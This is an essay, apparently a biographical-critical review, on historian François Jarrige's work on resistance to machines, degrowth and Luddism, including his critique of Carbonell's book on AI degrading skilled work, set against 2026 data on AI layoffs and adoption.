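*La ronde des bêtes* (2023) is the most specialized of these books and the closest to his early research. It is about the *manège*, a mechanism that animals turned by walking in a circle. Industrialization at first increased the demand for animal power. Bortzmeyer (2024) notes that the number of working animals in the French countryside peaked in the nineteenth century, not in the Middle Ages.

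Jarrige shows that farmers who kept their horses instead of buying a steam engine were often making a rational decision, although urban experts called them stupidly conservative in the newspapers. A steam engine was expensive, and its fire was dangerous near wooden buildings full of hay. It often broke down, and mechanics were scarce and expensive, whereas everyone on the farm knew how to look after a horse. People who sold machines also began using the suffering of animals as a sales argument.

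This is a stronger argument than the one about lost alternatives in general, because it concerns equipment that people used for decades rather than a plan on paper. But working animals did gradually disappear, so Jarrige can explain why farmers were right to wait, but he can't show that they should have waited forever. Some of the other experiments he has recovered were probably dead ends. In 1865, for example, a mechanic called Dorso proposed a locomotive driven by horses walking on moving belts on board, which would have had to pull the weight of the horses as well as the train.

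Jarrige's hostility to the phrase "energy transition" comes from this research. The phrase implies that one source of energy replaces another, as coal supposedly replaced muscle and water. He argues that old and new sources instead grew side by side, and that the world kept extracting more fossil fuel. He suspects that talk of a transition reassures people that reforms from above and "green" technology will be enough. This history is a good reason not to assume that wind and solar power will push out coal by themselves. But it cannot rule out a replacement that governments deliberately enforce, which earlier generations never attempted. Jarrige's own example of CFCs suggests that regulators can sometimes bring about such a replacement.

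Jarrige's answer is degrowth. *On arrête (parfois) le progrès* (2022), "Progress can (sometimes) be stopped", reverses the French saying that nobody can stop progress, and links the history of halted technologies to the case for producing less. His CV lists a closely related article on the *autodrome* of the Morvan, a motor-racing circuit near Dijon that promoters planned in 1907 and abandoned in 1909. He has also edited a collection on degrowth with Hélène Tordjman and, in 2025, written about its French origins with Vincent Liegey. A history of stopped projects is a good reply to technological fatalism, the belief that a technology will spread whatever anyone decides, but degrowth needs much more, because shrinking the output of a whole economy is far harder than stopping a racetrack or even a pesticide.

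*La nature en révolution* (2025), written with Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, Thomas Le Roux, Corinne Marache and Julien Vincent, returns to France alone, between 1780 and 1870. It covers nearly the same period as Jarrige's thesis, but its subject is the environment. With five historians working on a single country, it is a more manageable synthesis than *Technocritiques*.

### Were the critics right?

Jarrige has dozens of well-documented cases against the claim that nobody objected to a technology at the time, or that only ignorant people did, and one would be enough to refute it. He has also made it very hard to believe that machines spread simply because they were better. But he chose his cases because somebody objected, so he cannot tell from them how common objections were, or how often the critics' fears turned out to be wrong.

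Jarrige also cannot settle whether people would have been better off if the critics had won. A knitter could be right that a circular frame would ruin him, while cheaper stockings made thousands of other people slightly better off. To weigh these effects, a historian would need to compare wages, prices and health over several decades in places that adopted a machine and similar places that did not.

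In *Pour une critique ’raisonnée’ de la technique et de l’internet*, the engineer and historian Moatti (2016) objects to a French fashion for books on technology that are both academic and militant. He writes mainly about critics of the internet and does not name Jarrige, but his demand for evidence on both sides also applies to Jarrige's work. Contretemps criticizes *Technocritiques* for the opposite reason, arguing that an academic writing outside any movement is badly placed to advise one.

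Jarrige comes closest to weighing industry's benefits against its harms in a short article on the meaning of "industry" in *L'âge industriel*, a 2021 special issue of the popular history magazine L'Histoire. Over three centuries, he writes, industry accompanied a fourfold increase in Europe's population and, from the 1850s, helped life expectancy to double, but it also multiplied ecological damage and inequality. He calls the process "ambivalent". That is a fairer judgement than Hornborg's zero-sum game, which does not easily explain the rise in life expectancy.

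## Commentary on digital technology and AI

Jarrige's two 2004 articles in *L'Écologiste* were about the nineteenth century. He seems to have turned to the present in June 2006, when, according to his CV, the culture magazine *Chronic'art* published his "Le retour du roi Ludd ?" ("The return of King Ludd?"). In 2010 he contributed a study of French opposition to the railways to *Les Luddites en France*, a collection on resistance to industrialization and computerization. He first wrote about computers as the latest in a long line of machines, and he has mostly treated them that way since.

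### Universities, robots and schools

Jarrige's early articles on digital technology were about his own workplace. He and the historian Thomas Bouchet wrote one on the university "under digital hypnosis". In 2016 they published another with Guillaume Carnino, a historian of science and technology, in *Variations*, a journal of critical theory. They were writing about changes to their own jobs, as the Parisian printers were when they petitioned about mechanical presses in 1848.

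He then turned to robots. In 2016 an interviewer for the news site Rue89 asked him where all the machine-breakers had gone. In 2017 he published "Promesses robotiques et liquidation du politique" ("Robotic promises and the liquidation of politics") in the intellectual monthly *Esprit*. The article reads like an early version of his 2025 complaint about AI, that people who present a technology as inevitable leave nothing to debate.

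In 2019 he edited *Critiques de l'école numérique*, on digital technology in schools, with Cédric Biagini and Christophe Cailleaux, and told the magazine *Marianne* that the digital school had an ideology behind it, "the new religion of the age". In April 2020, with French schools closed by the pandemic, he and Carnino called remote teaching a Trojan horse for the digitization of life. That was too strong, since schools reopened within months, although teachers may well have kept some of the software.

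Jarrige called smart cities a dead end in a January 2020 note for a green think tank. That September, President Macron mocked opponents of 5G mobile networks as people who wanted to live like the Amish and go back to oil lamps. Jarrige replied in the online daily AOC that Macron had fallen into the trap of technosolutionism, the expectation that new technology will solve social or ecological problems without political change.

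By then he had also given his 2018 lecture at the Montréal cyberjustice laboratory, in a series called "Technocritiques of technoproducts". He spoke about the history of machine-breaking rather than analyzing algorithms. The chapter that followed in *AI and Law* is 29 pages long.

Jarrige repeatedly uses the word *déferlement*, which describes waves breaking on a shore, in his titles. He applied it to digital technology in 2015 and 2016, to technology in general in 2018, and to AI by 2025. The word conveys speed well, but it is an odd choice for a historian who wants people to stop thinking of technology as something that simply arrives, because it suggests something beyond democratic control.

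### Carbonell's translators

Jarrige's *Le travail au temps de l'IA* (*La Vie des idées*, November 2025) reviews *Un taylorisme augmenté* ("An augmented Taylorism"). The book is a short essay by Juan Sebastián Carbonell, a sociologist who did his doctoral fieldwork among car workers at the Peugeot plant in Mulhouse. Taylorism was the American engineer Frederick Taylor's method of splitting factory work into small, timed tasks that managers planned in advance.

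Carbonell argues that companies use AI to do the same thing to skilled occupations. In his account, AI simplifies and standardizes jobs whatever training they require, and he takes journalists, cancer doctors and translators as cases. He rejects both the hopeful view that AI will make workers more skilled and the view, common among economists, that it will split the labour market between well-paid experts and a badly paid remainder. In *L’IA, une machine à dégrader le travail*, an article for the news site Mediapart, Godin (2025) observes that the usual debate is limited to two outcomes, an economic boom or the disappearance of jobs. Carbonell thinks neither covers what happens to people who stay in work.

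Carbonell's clearest example is translators, who now correct machine translations instead of writing their own. The job still exists, but it is more tedious and less secure, and translators have lost control of the creative part. He calls this "machinic dispossession". He also stresses how much human work goes into AI, from badly paid people who label images to writers and artists whose work companies take for training, even when copyright protects it.

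This is persuasive about translation, where many customers will accept a text that is good enough. It is less obvious for cancer doctors, because a doctor who checks a program's reading of a scan still decides on the treatment and is responsible for it. Carbonell goes further, saying that companies bring in AI mainly to organize and control work, not to make it more efficient. Jarrige reports this approvingly and refers to Noble's work on machine tools. But an agency that pays a translator less to correct a draft than to write one is cutting its costs as well as tightening its control, so we cannot separate the two motives in the translators' case.

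Another difficulty is that work can be degraded before it is abolished, whereas Carbonell treats the two as alternatives. The earnings of English hand-loom weavers fell for decades before their trade all but disappeared. Likewise, if machine translations need less correction every year, agencies will eventually need fewer correctors. Jarrige was well placed to raise this difficulty, having published an article on weavers in 2013 whose subtitle translates as "archaeology of a vanished world".

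### Layoffs and daily work in 2026

So far, Carbonell is right that AI has abolished few jobs. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment related to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

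The count is a rough guide because it depends on what companies choose to announce. It can overstate AI's effect, since a firm in trouble may prefer to blame AI. It can also understate the effect, since it leaves out people who were never hired and freelancers who get fewer orders, as many translators do. Goldman did see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and some of these jobs are similar to the creative ones Carbonell writes about.

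Layoff figures cannot test Carbonell's main claim, which is about people who keep their jobs. Testing it would require following pay, pace and discretion in the same occupations over several years. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) suggests how far the change could have spread. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Augmented Taylorism may describe some trades very well, but most American employees do not yet work with AI all day.

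### Fatalism and Philippe Aghion

Jarrige adds several arguments to Carbonell's. He writes that strictly speaking AI does not exist, because the term covers competing techniques. Symbolic AI follows explicit rules, while connectionist AI uses artificial neural networks to learn patterns from data. His point is a useful reminder that the field had several possible paths. But he then adopts the French education ministry's definition, which covers services that process large amounts of data statistically and produce results comparable to human thought. This definition describes ChatGPT well enough for an argument about work.

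His main complaint is about the technological fatalism he sees taking hold in large companies, schools and public administration, where he says nobody may object or express doubt. He has a point about official enthusiasm. Régnauld (2026) recalls in *La sommation technologique* that Macron announced 109 billion euros for AI on the eve of an international summit. But many people do object, and later in the same review Jarrige mentions French associations that were campaigning against AI before the municipal elections and Dutch academics who had signed an open letter against its uncritical adoption in universities.

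Jarrige names Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on innovation and growth, as one of the people who encourage this fatalism. In Jarrige's summary, Aghion wants to remove every brake on AI in the name of progress and competitiveness, and ignores the environmental and political questions. Jarrige does not quote Aghion or refer to any of his works, and the summary is partly unfair. Aghion co-chaired the commission that advised the French government on AI in 2024. Its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, called for heavy investment and rapid adoption, but it also recommended more openness about AI's environmental impact and research into models with a smaller footprint. Jarrige could fairly answer that disclosing this impact does much less than limiting it.

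Aghion and Carbonell are closer on jobs than the review suggests, since neither predicts the end of work. In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, Aghion, Antonin, Bunel and colleagues (2020) found that French firms that automated tended to employ more people afterwards. This is good evidence against the fear of mass unemployment, at least for earlier kinds of automation. It does not answer Carbonell, because a firm can hire more people while giving them all worse jobs.

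### Luddite as insult and as model

Carbonell ends his book with a call for a Luddite renewal, meaning collective organization and democratic control over production and innovation. Jarrige uses this call to trace how the word has been used. "Luddite" became an insult for anyone afraid of technology, and for some forty years it has come back with each new controversy. Promoters of a technology use it to discredit their opponents, and some opponents adopt it as a model. Jarrige mentions the American environmentalist Kirkpatrick Sale, who called for a "neo-Luddite" movement against computers in the 1990s, and PMO, a group in Grenoble that ran "Luddite cafés" against the city's high-tech expansion. David Edgerton praised Luddism in the journal *Nature* in 2011, when he urged scientists to give up useless research.

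Jarrige has also helped make Luddism a model. In 2023 he wrote the entry on Luddism for a book supporting Soulèvements de la Terre, an environmental protest movement that the French government was trying to dissolve. His review is similarly close to its subject. He praises Carbonell for placing AI in the long history of disputes over machines, and the footnote to that history cites three of Jarrige's own books.

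By 2026 the word "Luddite" also served as a warning to governments. In *The new Luddite movement*, a *Financial Times* column, Cavendish (2026) suggested that voters who now hold placards outside data centres might start smashing the centres if governments do not slow AI down. She takes Ned Ludd for a real man, but her argument is close to Hobsbawm's, because she expects the threat of damage to win concessions.

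In *La propriété du monde de la révolution industrielle à l’intelligence artificielle* (October 2026), the artist Chatonsky distinguishes five responses to machines, both in the nineteenth century and now: refusing them, regulating them, taking them over, mastering the knowledge behind them, and trusting in progress. These categories suit Jarrige's own evidence better than the single label "Luddism", which would hide the differences among the petitioners of 1848.

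### Cochoy's case against Luddism

Jarrige contrasts Carbonell with Franck Cochoy, a sociologist of markets in Toulouse who published "Pour l'antiluddisme" ("For anti-Luddism") in AOC in June 2025. Labourdette (2025), in *Trouble in Intelligence*, gives a sympathetic account of the article. Cochoy thinks people condescend to AI by describing it as a second-rate imitation of their own minds. He compares this "e-Luddism" to racism, sexism and contempt for the intelligence of animals. He prefers the term "machine intelligence", and wants people to accept that several kinds of intelligence exist and can live together.

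Jarrige calls these arguments strange and abstract, and says they come close to accusing critics of AI of racism. The comparison is certainly there, but Jarrige leaves out Cochoy's observation that AI draws almost entirely on human creations, which is very close to Carbonell's point about writers and artists. He also omits Cochoy's qualification that the welcome should be open but prudent, and democratic. Even a hostile reply, Bonanni (2025), in *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, includes this qualification, though Bonanni finds it empty because nobody recommends a reckless and undemocratic welcome.

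The better objection to Cochoy is that he has chosen the wrong Luddites as his example. The stocking-knitters of Romilly objected to circular frames because the frames knitted so fast, not because they thought the frames couldn't knit. Similarly, a translator can think a machine translates brilliantly and still object to the pay for correcting it. Bonanni, who writes on revolutionary ecology, instead argues on Cochoy's terms. He says that computers calculate without understanding, and that anyone who calls them intelligent reduces human beings to calculators. Cochoy is more convincing here, because he warns that people who defend human superiority by listing what machines can't do will have to keep shortening the list.

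Bonanni wants people to boycott AI in daily life, obstruct new data centres and spoil events that promote AI. Other technocritics think outright refusal is a mistake, and the dispute between Régnauld and Allier and Lapière-Bourrély is partly about this. Guillaud (2026), in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, welcomes Régnauld's book because it rejects calls both to merge with technology and to burn everything. He wants criticism to be democratic and tied to particular situations.

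When Jarrige asks how people can resist AI, most of his examples are refusals. But he also regrets that Carbonell did not study resistance in offices, factories, schools and unions, or look closely at the people who install AI in organizations. This is his most useful criticism of the book, and it comes from his experience in the archives.

A group of researchers in Toulouse has declared a "conscientious objection" to generative AI in universities and schools. Labourdette (2025), in *The Dead End of Digital Conscientious Objection*, thinks their intention is healthy but would rather critics use the tools and learn to master them. Resistance among academics is easy to study because they publish their objections. They also tend to have more secure jobs than freelance translators, who may be resisting without publishing open letters.

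### Mirages and abilities

Jarrige writes of technological "mirages" and of experts who profit from the dream of AI they sell. His target is mostly the promise that AI will free people from labour, and he does not say that AI fails to work. Even so, his language was easier to defend in November 2025 than a year later. In November 2026 three computer scientists posted a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they credited an AI model with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

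Carbonell's translators would recognize that division of labour. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, about 70% of whom said that their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. AI threatens their work because it does that work so well. Carbonell's argument therefore does not depend on AI being overrated, and Jarrige weakens it when he mixes the two complaints.

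Scepticism about AI's usefulness for ordinary office work has stronger support. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. Companies have so far found it harder to make money from AI than its promoters suggested, even though the systems have become far more capable.

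Jarrige's review is about work and does not discuss alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), loss of human control or extinction. Nor is any statement by him on AI from 2026 easy to find. The most closely related items on his CV are editions of two older works. In 2008 he and Jean-Baptiste Fressoz edited extracts from Eugène Huzar's *La fin du monde par la science* ("The end of the world through science"), an 1855 book about science becoming more powerful faster than people can foresee its effects. In 2014 he co-wrote an afterword to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people depend on a machine for everything and die when it breaks down. Neither Huzar nor Forster was writing about a machine with aims of its own, so these editions don't show what Jarrige thinks about that danger.
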